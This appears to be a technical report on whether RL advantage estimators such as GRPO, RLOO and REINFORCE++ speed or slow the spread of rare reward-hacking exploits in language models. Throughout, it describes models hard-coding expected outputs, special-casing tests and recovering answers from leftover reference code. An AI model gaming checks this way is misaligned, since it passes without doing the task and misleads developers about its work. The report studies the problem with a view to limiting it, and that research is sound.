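# PPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and GRPO Variants Compared: Does the Advantage Estimator Slow the Growth of Rare Exploits?

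## Rare exploits, rewards and the role of the advantage

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted answers more likely. The method suits mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, used to train a coding model. The developers had their own models write candidate unit tests for each task, kept the tests that a majority of candidates agreed on, and rewarded the new model's code for passing them.

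A program that scores a model's outputs during training usually checks something narrower than what its developers want. A model can therefore pass without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, and training then makes the trick more common along with everything else that passes. Developers use several rules for turning rewards into updates, and these rules weigh a rare success differently, so some of them may slow or stop the spread of a trick.

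### The training loop

One step of training has four parts, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out as follows.

1. The model writes G complete responses to the same prompt. Each response is a *rollout*, and the G rollouts together are a *group*.
2. A program, the *verifier*, gives each rollout a reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. A formula turns each reward into an *advantage*. In its simplest form the advantage is the reward minus a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward to be expected on that prompt.
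4. The update changes the model's parameters so that rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and rollouts with negative advantages less so.

The next step samples from the updated model, so a behavior that received a positive advantage tends to appear more often in the next batch, where it can receive another.

### Exploits and genuine solutions

A *genuine solution* is a rollout that passes the verifier by doing the intended task, and an *exploit* is one that passes without doing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives two examples from coding: hard-coding, where the program directly outputs the values the tests expect, and special-casing, where the program is too narrow to work beyond the tests.

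Exploits can make up a much larger share of rewarded rollouts than of all rollouts. In an early training run of the coding-agent project *Maco-RL* (2026), the model recovered the answer from leftover copies of the reference code, for instance in build folders and package caches. It did this in 12.33 percent of all rollouts on one family of tasks but in 42.84 percent of the rewarded ones. The second figure matters more for training because updates reinforce the rewarded rollouts.

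Exploits can also spread from a near-zero rate. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and an editable file containing the test. They first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2 percent cheated, and then ran reinforcement learning. Hacking began near zero but peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training in two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In Llama3.1-8B, which had the same preparation, it stayed near zero throughout. A rewarded exploit therefore does not always become common, and why the models differ is not well understood.

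*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Special-casing the tests is very easy to reproduce because the same few lines of code pass every time.

Most of the arithmetic uses one example, a difficult coding prompt on which genuine attempts almost never pass the tests. One rollout in a thousand special-cases the tests, meaning that it recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The *exploit rate* e, the probability that a rollout uses the exploit, is 0.001. The *pass rate* p, the probability that a rollout passes by any means, is also about 0.001, because almost no other rollouts pass.

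### The policy gradient and the baseline

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. Training tries to maximize the expected reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, that is simply the pass rate:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=p.$$

To improve $J$ one needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, but a piece of calculus makes the sum unnecessary. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

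$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it from a sample of rollouts. The equation is the policy-gradient formula, and REINFORCE is the algorithm that applies it directly. The factor $\nabla\log\pi$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction.

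The estimate is noisy. The usual remedy, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, both derive, is to replace $r$ by $r-b$, where $b$ is the baseline. The replacement leaves the expected update unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the response just sampled, because the extra term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

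The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient.

The running example shows the cancellation in numbers. Suppose only two things can happen, the exploit or a failure, and one adjustable number $z$, the log-odds of the exploit, decides between them. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for the exploit and $-p$ for a failure. The expected update is then

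$$p(1-b)(1-p)+(1-p)(0-b)(-p)=p(1-p),$$

which is 0.000999 for every choice of $b$. With no baseline, the one exploit in a thousand does all the work. With $b=p$, the exploit has an advantage of 0.999 and each of the 999 failures has an advantage of −0.001. Pushing the failures down also pushes the exploit up, by exactly the amount that the smaller advantage took away.

The baseline changes how much updates vary around that average, but for a rare exploit, a baseline near the pass rate has very little effect. In this two-outcome model, a baseline equal to the pass rate removes all the variance of a single-rollout update when p is 0.5, but only about 0.2 percent of it when p is 0.001. Nearly all the noise at that stage comes from whether the exploit appears in the sample at all, and subtracting 0.001 from the rewards barely reduces it.

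The proof has two limits that matter when comparing estimators. First, it covers only subtracting a baseline. Dividing the advantages by a number computed from the rewards changes the size of the update, and can change how much one prompt counts relative to another. Second, the proof assumes that the baseline is independent of the sampled response, which is not quite true of an average that includes the response's own reward.

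### What the expected update favors

The reward is the only information about a response's quality in the formula. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) states this formally. The objective is the probability of acceptance, averaged over prompts, so it depends only on how often the model passes. If training follows the exact gradient, this average can never fall, but the share of passes that are hacks may rise, fall or stay the same.

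On the hard prompt, almost every pass is an exploit, so as long as genuine solutions stay that rare, a higher pass rate means a higher exploit rate. On an easier prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and the same exploit rate of 0.001, only one pass in 500 is an exploit. If the pass rate rose to 1 with the mix of passes unchanged, the exploit rate would only double, to 0.002.

A penalty for drifting away from the starting model can leave the proportion of exploits among passing responses unchanged and still let exploits take over on the hard prompt. Many developers add such a penalty, usually the KL divergence, with a strength β. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) recall in *Wrong the Same Way* that the best possible policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. All passing responses get the same multiplier, so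 the proportion of exploits among them does not change. But on the hard prompt, nearly all passing responses were exploits to begin with. With β = 0.1, the odds of passing grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the exploit rate rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 96 percent.

The only barrier to an exploit's growth is an initial probability of zero. In the model of training that Rad and colleagues analyze, a behavior that starts at zero stays there because there is never a success to reinforce. A behavior with a probability of one in a thousand should still appear repeatedly when a training run samples many thousands of rollouts.

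### Four families of estimator

An *advantage estimator* is the rule used in the third part of the loop. This report mainly compares four families. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from a partial response. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt. REINFORCE++ normalizes over the whole batch of prompts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares a rollout with the mean of its group and divides by the standard deviation (spread) of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

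| Estimator | What it subtracts | What it divides by | Rollouts needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The critic's prediction, token by token | Nothing in the basic formula | 1 |
| RLOO | The mean reward of the other rollouts in the group | Nothing | 2 or more |
| REINFORCE++ | The batch mean; one variant subtracts the group mean first | The batch standard deviation | 1, or 2 or more for the variant |
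| GRPO | The group mean | The group standard deviation | 2 or more |
| Dr. GRPO | The group mean | Nothing | 2 or more |

These algorithms differ in more than how they estimate the advantage. PPO and GRPO also clip the update, so they stop pushing a token's probability further once it has moved far enough in one batch. Lambert points out that RLOO's advantage would work with the same clipping. GRPO also usually puts the drift penalty in the loss, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward. An experiment that swaps one named algorithm for another may therefore change several things at once, and a difference in hacking need not come from the estimator.

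### Speed, growth and endpoint

The claim that an estimator reduces reward hacking could mean that the exploit rate grows more slowly, does not grow at all, or settles at a lower level. Each of these meanings needs different evidence.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measure how quickly hacking grows by its *onset*, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. In 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, they found that the initial exploit rate alone does not determine the onset; some models that hacked more at the start reached it later. They varied model size, the choice and order of prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt, but not the advantage estimator.

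A rewarded exploit can become less likely during training if the same prompt has a much more common genuine solution. Suppose the genuine solution has probability 0.5, the exploit has 0.001, and many different failures share the rest. If each response has its own adjustable score, and probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, the exact gradient raises the score of response $i$ at a rate of $\pi_i(r_i-p)$. That is about 0.25 for the genuine solution and 0.0005 for the exploit. Because probabilities must sum to one, this gap makes the exploit's log-probability fall at a rate of about 0.12, even though the exploit has a positive advantage every time the model produces it. Li and colleagues describe the same rich-get-richer tendency between any two equally rewarded responses. The hard prompt has no such competing solution, so the exploit grows there.

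The *endpoint*, the behavior at which training settles, is another separate matter. Rad and colleagues studied it for a related problem, asking whether a verifier's random mistakes change how fast a model learns or where it ends up. In their theoretical model and their experiments on Python tasks, the outcome depends on whether the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it does, the mistakes mostly slow learning, and the trained model still ends up correct.

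That result does not apply directly to exploits. It assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, but a program that special-cases the tests always passes. The equations would therefore count such a program as a correct answer. They predict that, among equally rewarded behaviors, the one with the highest starting probability comes to dominate, and on the hard prompt that is the exploit.

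The share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data can affect how fast hacking grows or where it levels off, and one experiment found both effects. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples each, with cheating in 5, 10 or 20 percent of them, and then trained the models with GRPO. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only speed, and all three versions reached a hacking rate of about 0.8. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 5 percent version leveled off at about 0.19, while the other two reached roughly 0.45 to 0.52. An advantage estimator could plausibly have either effect, so evidence that it delays hacking in one model would not show how it changes the final level in another.

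Limited training budgets make the distinction even harder to draw. If a run stops at step 500, an exploit that would have taken over at step 800 looks the same as one that never would have. Deng and colleagues assign the last step of training as the onset for any run that has not reached one half by then. This is reasonable for predicting onsets, but it doesn't separate runs that would have reached one half later from runs that never would have. An experiment has to run until the exploit rate stops changing to support a claim about endpoints, whereas a claim about speed only requires the curves to separate.

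## Leave-one-out and group-mean estimators, with and without the standard deviation

GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO all compare a rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts on the same prompt. GRPO also divides the result by the group standard deviation, and this is the only difference between the three that changes how much a rare exploit counts relative to the rest of the batch.

### The three formulas

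Write $r_1,\dots,r_G$ for the rewards in a group. Their mean and standard deviation are

$$\bar r=\frac1G\sum_j r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j(r_j-\bar r)^2},$$

and the three advantages for rollout $i$ are

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},\qquad A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=r_i-\bar r,\qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage.

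Kool and colleagues proposed RLOO in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. RLOO's baseline does not depend on the rollout being scored, so the baseline proof applies exactly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid using PPO's critic. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right".

The published Dr. GRPO removes both the division by σ and GRPO's averaging of the loss over the tokens of each response. With this averaging, a token in a 100-token response counts four times as much as a token in a 400-token response with the same advantage. Among passing responses this favors short ones, and a program that special-cases a few tests may well be shorter than one that solves the task. The averaging is part of the loss, so developers can combine it with any advantage estimator. *Understanding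 R1-Zero-Like Training* found it in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined. Below, "Dr. GRPO" refers only to removing the division by σ.

### Leaving one rollout out

Call RLOO's baseline $b_i$. The rewards of the whole group add up to $r_i+(G-1)b_i$, so

$$r_i-\bar r=r_i-\frac{r_i+(G-1)b_i}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

Dr. GRPO's advantage is therefore RLOO's advantage times $(G-1)/G$ for every rollout, regardless of the rewards. In groups of eight the factor is 7/8, and raising Dr. GRPO's learning rate by one seventh makes the two algorithms identical. If the loss contains a KL penalty, Dr. GRPO's smaller advantages make the penalty relatively stronger. Multiplying the penalty coefficient β by the same factor corrects for this.

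The equation also shows that including a response's own reward in its baseline does little harm, because it only multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$.

Switching from GRPO to RLOO leaves each rollout out of its own baseline and also removes the division by σ. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, tells readers who make the switch to expect something "slightly cleaner, not different in kind." That fairly describes the first change but not the second, which adjusting the learning rate cannot undo.

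### What the division does to an update

With rewards of 0 and 1, a group is fully described by the number of passes, $k$. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the passing rollouts and $\bar s_-$ for its average over the failing ones. Under Dr. GRPO each pass has advantage $1-k/G$ and each failure $-k/G$, so the group's update is

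$$\frac1G\left[k\Big(1-\frac kG\Big)\bar s_+-(G-k)\frac kG\,\bar s_-\right]=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)=\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

GRPO divides every advantage by σ, so its update is $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, while RLOO's is $\frac{G}{G-1}\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the GRPO version the group-standard-deviation identity. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the identity holds for any model and group size, as long as the rollouts come from the current model.

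All three updates have the same direction, from the failing rollouts toward the passing ones, and differ only in their multiplier. Suppose a group contains three genuine solutions, one exploit and four failures. The exploit contributes a quarter of $\bar s_+$ under all three rules, because $\bar s_+$ is an unweighted average over the passing rollouts. So none of the rules can favor genuine solutions over exploits within a group. The choice between them can affect an exploit only by changing the weight of one group relative to another.

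### One pass in eight

Suppose a group of eight rollouts on the hard prompt contains one exploit and seven failures. The mean reward is 0.125 and σ is $\sqrt7/8$, or about 0.331. The table compares this group with one from an easier prompt, where four of the eight pass.

| Groups of eight | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the lone pass | 2.65 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Advantage of each of the seven failures | −0.38 | −0.125 | −0.14 |
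| Weight of the one-in-eight group | 0.331 | 0.109 | 0.125 |
| Weight of the four-in-eight group | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.286 |
| One-in-eight weight as a share of four-in-eight weight | 66% | 44% | 44% |

Much of the gap between 2.65 and 0.875 is a difference of scale. Dividing by σ at least doubles every advantage, since σ is never more than one half, and a lower learning rate can offset that. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gets 2.47 instead of 2.65, which is also a change of scale that affects all groups alike.) The important comparison is in the last row, where dividing by σ makes the group with the lone exploit about 1.5 times as heavy relative to an evenly split group.

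Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, point out that dividing by σ can amplify advantages in a group of eight by at most 1.5 times relative to an evenly split group, because no mixed group of eight has a smaller σ than one with a single pass. For even G, this cap is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$, which gives about 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4.0 for groups of 64. Sampling larger groups therefore lets the division amplify rare passes more.

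Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the advantage of a lone failure. Suppose seven of eight rollouts for a prompt use the exploit and the other makes a genuine attempt that fails. The genuine attempt has an advantage of −2.65 under GRPO and −0.875 under Dr. GRPO.

### Silent groups

When all rollouts in a group pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean. The advantages under Dr. GRPO and RLOO are then zero. GRPO's formula becomes zero divided by zero, and implementations treat the result as zero. Such a group is *silent*, and for a prompt with pass rate $p$ its probability is

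$$P(\text{silent})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If an exploit appears in one in a thousand responses and groups have eight responses each, 99.2 percent of groups don't contain it. About one group in 125 does, and nearly all of those contain it exactly once, so the one-in-eight group above is typical of groups that contain the exploit.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) reports almost the same numbers for genuine solutions. Under one prompt format, the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model answered only 0.08 percent of grade-school math questions correctly, so 99.4 percent of groups of eight would be all wrong. Of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step run, only about 40 would have had any signal. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3 percent.

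Silent groups are common in ordinary training too. Bay and Yearick took the rates at which Llama-3.1-8B solved 215,608 math problems and calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would be silent, as would 17 percent of groups of 64. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four during one training run and found that 69 percent were silent, mostly because every attempt failed. They also show that the average pass rate underestimates how many groups are silent. Their model's average of 0.325 would predict 56 percent for groups of two, but they measured 90 percent, because the model never solved 57.5 percent of the prompts and always solved another 22.5 percent.

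The three rules get no update from 99 percent of the groups on the hard prompt, but this does not protect against rare exploits. A group in which every rollout failed contains no exploit to reinforce, and a group in which the exploit appears next to a failure does produce an update. In the two-outcome model, where a rollout is either the exploit or a failure, RLOO's expected update per group is still $p(1-p)=0.000999$, because the rare groups with an exploit contribute about 0.125 each, which makes up for the groups that contribute zero.

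Steps without a rewarded rollout make growth irregular. Hou also trained the model on bare questions, where 0.23 percent of answers were correct at the start, or about 0.6 in each step's 256 rollouts. After 80 steps, two runs that differed only in random seed had reached 8.9 and 1.3 percent accuracy. An exploit that occurs in one in a thousand rollouts would appear about once every four steps of that size. Its onset could vary a great deal between otherwise identical runs, so an apparent difference between estimators tested on one or two seeds could easily be due to chance.

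The three rules also stop updating the model on a prompt once every rollout uses the exploit, because all the rollouts then pass. They no longer strengthen the exploit, but the reward doesn't push the model away from it either.

A group whose rewards are all equal can still change the model if the loss contains other terms. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into six bins by reward variance and measured what contributed to the gradient in each. The reward's contribution shrank with the variance, while the contribution from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied output, was the same in every bin. On the hard prompt, then, a KL penalty acts in every group, while the reward acts only in the one group in 125 that contains the exploit. The penalty's effect is weak at first, though, because it grows with the distance from the starting model.

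Some developers see silent groups, in which every sample gets the same reward, as wasted computation. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. On the hard prompt, nearly every mixed group contains the exploit, so each step would include more exploit samples. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the filter needed 3.5 times as many samples.

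The other remedy is to replace the group mean with a fixed number. Nie and colleagues gave every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school math for 200 steps with groups of four. Accuracy reached 73.8 percent, compared with 28.4 percent using the group mean and 25.5 percent before training. They call the group-mean rule DrGRPO, but it divides by σ, so it is GRPO as defined here. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed to 85.8 percent with fixed advantages against 81.7 percent with the group mean, as one would expect if silent groups were the main problem.

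The fixed rule is the same as a baseline of 0.5 with the learning rate doubled, so its expected update points in the same direction as RLOO's. On the hard prompt, almost every group contains only failures, and under the fixed rule the tiny updates away from failure in these groups supply about half of the expected push toward the exploit. Growth would then depend somewhat less on when the exploit first appears. The fixed rule also keeps reinforcing an exploit after it has taken over, when the group-based rules have stopped producing updates.

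### Difficulty bias

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* dropped the division by the standard deviation σ because of what it calls "question-level difficulty bias." On very easy and very hard prompts, nearly all rollouts get the same reward, so σ is small and dividing by it gives those prompts more weight. The true gradient of the average pass rate contains no such factor. The paper adds that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which scales all prompts equally.

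Despite this "bias", GRPO still gives hard prompts less weight than medium ones. A group with one success in eight has a weight of 0.331, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Dividing by the standard deviation only makes this discount smaller than it is under Dr. GRPO and RLOO.

Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the discount by an amount that depends on the group size, and most theoretical statements assume very large groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for such groups, the division raises the share of the total update that goes to extreme prompts (pass rates below 10 or above 90 percent) from 13.9 to 24.7 percent on their set of math problems. In their simulated training run with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

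The difference between theory and practice is greater for rarer behaviors. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation would multiply the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 by nearly 16, relative to a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5. With groups of eight, the factor is about 1.4. A mixed group of eight has a pass rate of at least one in eight, so whenever a one-in-a-thousand exploit appears, GRPO scales it as if it succeeded at least one time in eight.

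### The case for keeping the division

Lambert objects that dropping the division by the standard deviation reduces the weight of questions where only one or two rollouts succeed. These may be the hardest questions, where a success teaches the model most. Bay and Yearick's simulation illustrates this with 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable number, trained for 150 steps. The hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. If both used the same learning rate, some of that gap comes from GRPO's larger steps on every prompt.

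The argument for dividing by the standard deviation depends on rare passes being genuine. Each of the three rules assigns the same advantage to a lone pass in eight attempts, whether it is a real solution or special-cases the test. On a prompt where genuine attempts almost never pass, the lone pass is more likely to be an exploit, and the division then gives extra weight to the wrong behavior. Whether to keep the division therefore depends on whether the developer trusts the verifier on hard prompts.

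Ge and colleagues give a more technical defense of dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is a prompt's pass rate. They prove that the curvature of the pass rate, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move, is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. In optimization theory, steps should be larger where curvature is low, and the division enlarges the steps on prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1. They also prove that GRPO can converge faster with the division than without it.

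The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified model, prompts that do not interfere with one another, and a single correct answer to each prompt. The last assumption excludes prompts that have both a genuine solution and an exploit. But it nearly holds for the hard prompt, where the exploit is almost the only answer that passes, so faster convergence there means learning the exploit faster.

### Ablations on clean rewards

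Several experiments in 2026 swapped these rules on tasks where the reward was reliable, and most found small differences in accuracy.

In the most careful comparison of GRPO with the same rule without division by the standard deviation, Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three seeds per rule. GRPO finished ahead by 2.1 percentage points on easier grade-school problems, 2.9 on harder grade-school problems and 4.2 on a set of competition problems. Its lead on the harder grade-school problems narrowed from about 7 points at step 300 to 2.9 at step 500, which suggests that the division mainly sped up learning there. With a 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 68 percent of its training prompts, the two rules finished about level, at 85.9 percent with the division and 86.1 without. On a harder training set, the division led by about 6 points on held-out problems, but that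 result comes from one seed.

Hou instead found a slight advantage for Dr. GRPO, which reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent on two seeds, against 52.6 percent for standard GRPO, but the gap was no larger than the difference between seeds. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared GRPO with RLOO on six math benchmarks. GRPO averaged 49.96 percent over three seeds, and a single RLOO run scored 49.93 percent.

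These results provide little evidence about rare exploits. Suppose an exploit works on one percent of the training prompts, and the policy goes from almost never using it on those prompts to always using it. The average training reward would rise by about one point, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds in most of these experiments. Policies trained with two different estimators could reach the same accuracy and still behave completely differently on those prompts.

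One experiment on clean rewards found a large difference. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Dropping the division by the standard deviation barely changed accuracy, which was 30.2 percent with it and 29.3 percent without. But the share of correctly formatted outputs, 4.7 percent before training, rose to 76 percent with the division and fell to zero without it, averaged over five runs. *GDPO* attributes this to unstable training. The identity for a single pass-or-fail reward doesn't apply when there are two rewards, so the result does not carry over directly to an exploit of one verifier. It does show that dropping the division can keep a rewarded behavior from spreading, even when accuracy barely changes.

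## Normalizing over the whole batch: REINFORCE++

REINFORCE++ also divides by a standard deviation, but computes it over every rollout in the training step, so all prompts share one divisor. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, recommending one for general chat training and the other for reasoning and tool use.

### The two algorithms

The *batch-mean version* needs only one rollout per prompt.

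1. The model writes one response to each of N prompts, and the verifier scores them.
2. The trainer computes the mean $\mu_B$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_B$ of all N rewards.
3. It subtracts $\mu_B$ from each reward and divides the result by $\sigma_B$.

The *group-mean version* samples G rollouts for each prompt.

1. The trainer subtracts the group mean $\bar r$ from each reward, as GRPO does.
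2. It computes the standard deviation $\tilde\sigma_B$ of these centered rewards over the whole batch.
3. It divides every centered reward by $\tilde\sigma_B$.

In symbols,

$$A_i^{\text{batch-mean}}=\frac{r_i-\mu_B}{\sigma_B},\qquad A_i^{\text{group-mean}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\tilde\sigma_B}.$$

Both versions then use PPO's clipped update. Hu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward in the batch-mean version and add it to the loss in the group-mean version. The *REINFORCE++* page in the documentation for Swift, a training library, puts the penalty in the reward for the group-mean version too.

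Hu and colleagues also say that the batch-mean version works best with rewards of −1 and 1. Without a KL penalty, this choice should make no difference, because rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

### One divisor for all prompts

Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number cannot change how much one prompt counts relative to another, so the group-mean version lacks GRPO's extra weight on groups whose rewards are nearly all the same. It is in effect Dr. GRPO with a learning rate that changes from step to step.

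According to Bay and Yearick, GRPO with very large groups maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is a prompt's pass rate, instead of the average pass rate. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small gain in pass rate raises the objective most on very hard and very easy prompts. With a divisor shared across the batch, the same gain raises the objective equally on every prompt.

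The batch-mean version gives the same weighting, even though its baseline can be far from a prompt's own pass rate. Suppose half the batch passes. On the hard prompt, an exploit then has an advantage of 0.5 before the division, and each failure has −0.5. By the baseline proof, the expected push toward the exploit is still p(1 − p), up to the shared divisor, but the updates are noisier because the baseline is a poor estimate of the reward on that prompt. The divisor in this batch is also 0.5, so the final advantages are +1 and −1, as in the fixed rule that Nie and colleagues tested. Like that rule, the batch-mean version has no silent groups on the hard prompt, and it keeps reinforcing an exploit that has already taken over.

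### The proof that group normalization is biased

Hu and colleagues argue against GRPO by proving that its advantage estimate is biased. They assume that each reward in a group is a true baseline plus independent Gaussian noise, $r_i=\theta+\epsilon_i$, so $\epsilon_i$ is the rollout's true advantage. An unbiased estimate would average to $\epsilon_i$ over many redraws of the other rollouts.

GRPO's estimate misses for two reasons. The group mean contains the rollout's own reward, so subtracting it shrinks $\epsilon_i$ by a factor of $1-1/G$. The divisor $D$ contains the rollout's own reward as well, and its square averages

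$$\mathbb{E}[D^2\mid\epsilon_i]=\frac{(G-1)^2}{G^2}\,\sigma^2+\frac{G-1}{G^2}\,\epsilon_i^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the true spread of the noise. A rollout with an unusual reward therefore inflates its own divisor, and the amount of shrinkage differs from rollout to rollout.

The conclusion is right, but it relies on a strict standard under which any constant factor counts as bias, including Dr. GRPO's (G − 1)/G and REINFORCE++'s own division by the batch standard deviation. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) instead judge estimators by the direction of the expected gradient. A group-mean baseline passes that test exactly, because it shortens the expected gradient without changing its direction. The objection then applies only to the part of GRPO's divisor that varies, and with pass-or-fail rewards that part only reweights whole groups.

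*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) gives a separate proof for pass-or-fail rewards, restricted to groups with at least one pass and one failure. On a very easy prompt, a passing rollout should get an advantage near zero. But a mixed group of eight contains at least one failure, so GRPO gives each pass an advantage of at least 0.38. Within mixed groups, the group-mean version of REINFORCE++ also compares each rollout with the group's mean, so a batch-wide divisor would not fix this overestimate.

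Hu and colleagues also object that the advantage explodes when all rewards in a group are nearly equal. This can happen with finer-grained rewards, but not with pass-or-fail ones. Wei and colleagues note that with pass-or-fail rewards and groups of up to 16, a group containing both passes and failures has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. In one of their simulated control tasks, where rewards are continuous, the 95th percentile of the group standard deviations grew to 657 times the 5th percentile.

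Fractional rewards can cause the same problem. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained recommenders on the share of human responders who had named a title. Dividing by the group standard deviation can give a title named by one of 40 people the same advantage as one named by all 40. One of their runs diverged, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47, but a later run with controls on response length trained normally.

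### How the rest of the batch sets the boost

A batch can also have a very small standard deviation. In the batch-mean version, if k of N rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}.$$

If only one of 1,024 rollouts passes, its advantage is about 32, and each failure's is −0.03. If 512 pass, each pass has an advantage of 1. The formula is the same as GRPO's with the whole batch as one group, but the maximum advantage is far larger than in a group of eight, where it is 2.65.

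The group-mean version gives nearly the same result in the sparse batch. The centered rewards are 0.875 for the pass, −0.125 for each of the other seven samples in its group, and zero for everything else. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.875/1024}$, or 0.029, so the pass has an advantage of about 30 and the other seven have advantages of about −4.3 each.

Here is the advantage of a lone exploit on the hard prompt in three batches of 1,024, with groups of eight for the rules that use groups.

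| The rest of the batch | Batch-mean version | Group-mean version | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other rollout fails | 32 | 30 | 2.65 |
| Four of eight pass in every other group | 1.0 | 1.75 | 2.65 |
| About half the other groups pass entirely, the rest fail entirely | 1.0 | 30 | 2.65 |

In the last batch, half of all rollouts pass, yet the group-mean version still gives the exploit an advantage of 30. The rewards within every other group are identical, so subtracting the group mean turns them into zeros, which shrink the standard deviation. Swift also offers GRPO with batch scaling, which subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards. That rule would give the exploit an advantage of only 1.75, although a paper could fairly describe either rule as "group mean, batch standard deviation."

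Dividing by the batch standard deviation scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so it doesn't favor the exploit over other rollouts in that batch. In the sparse batch, where only the exploit passes, this factor determines how far the model moves on that step compared with other steps. In the batch-mean version, the update equals the batch standard deviation times the difference between the average passing and average failing gradients. That multiplier is 0.031 with one pass and 0.5 with 512 passes, which is 16 times larger. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be 256 times larger.

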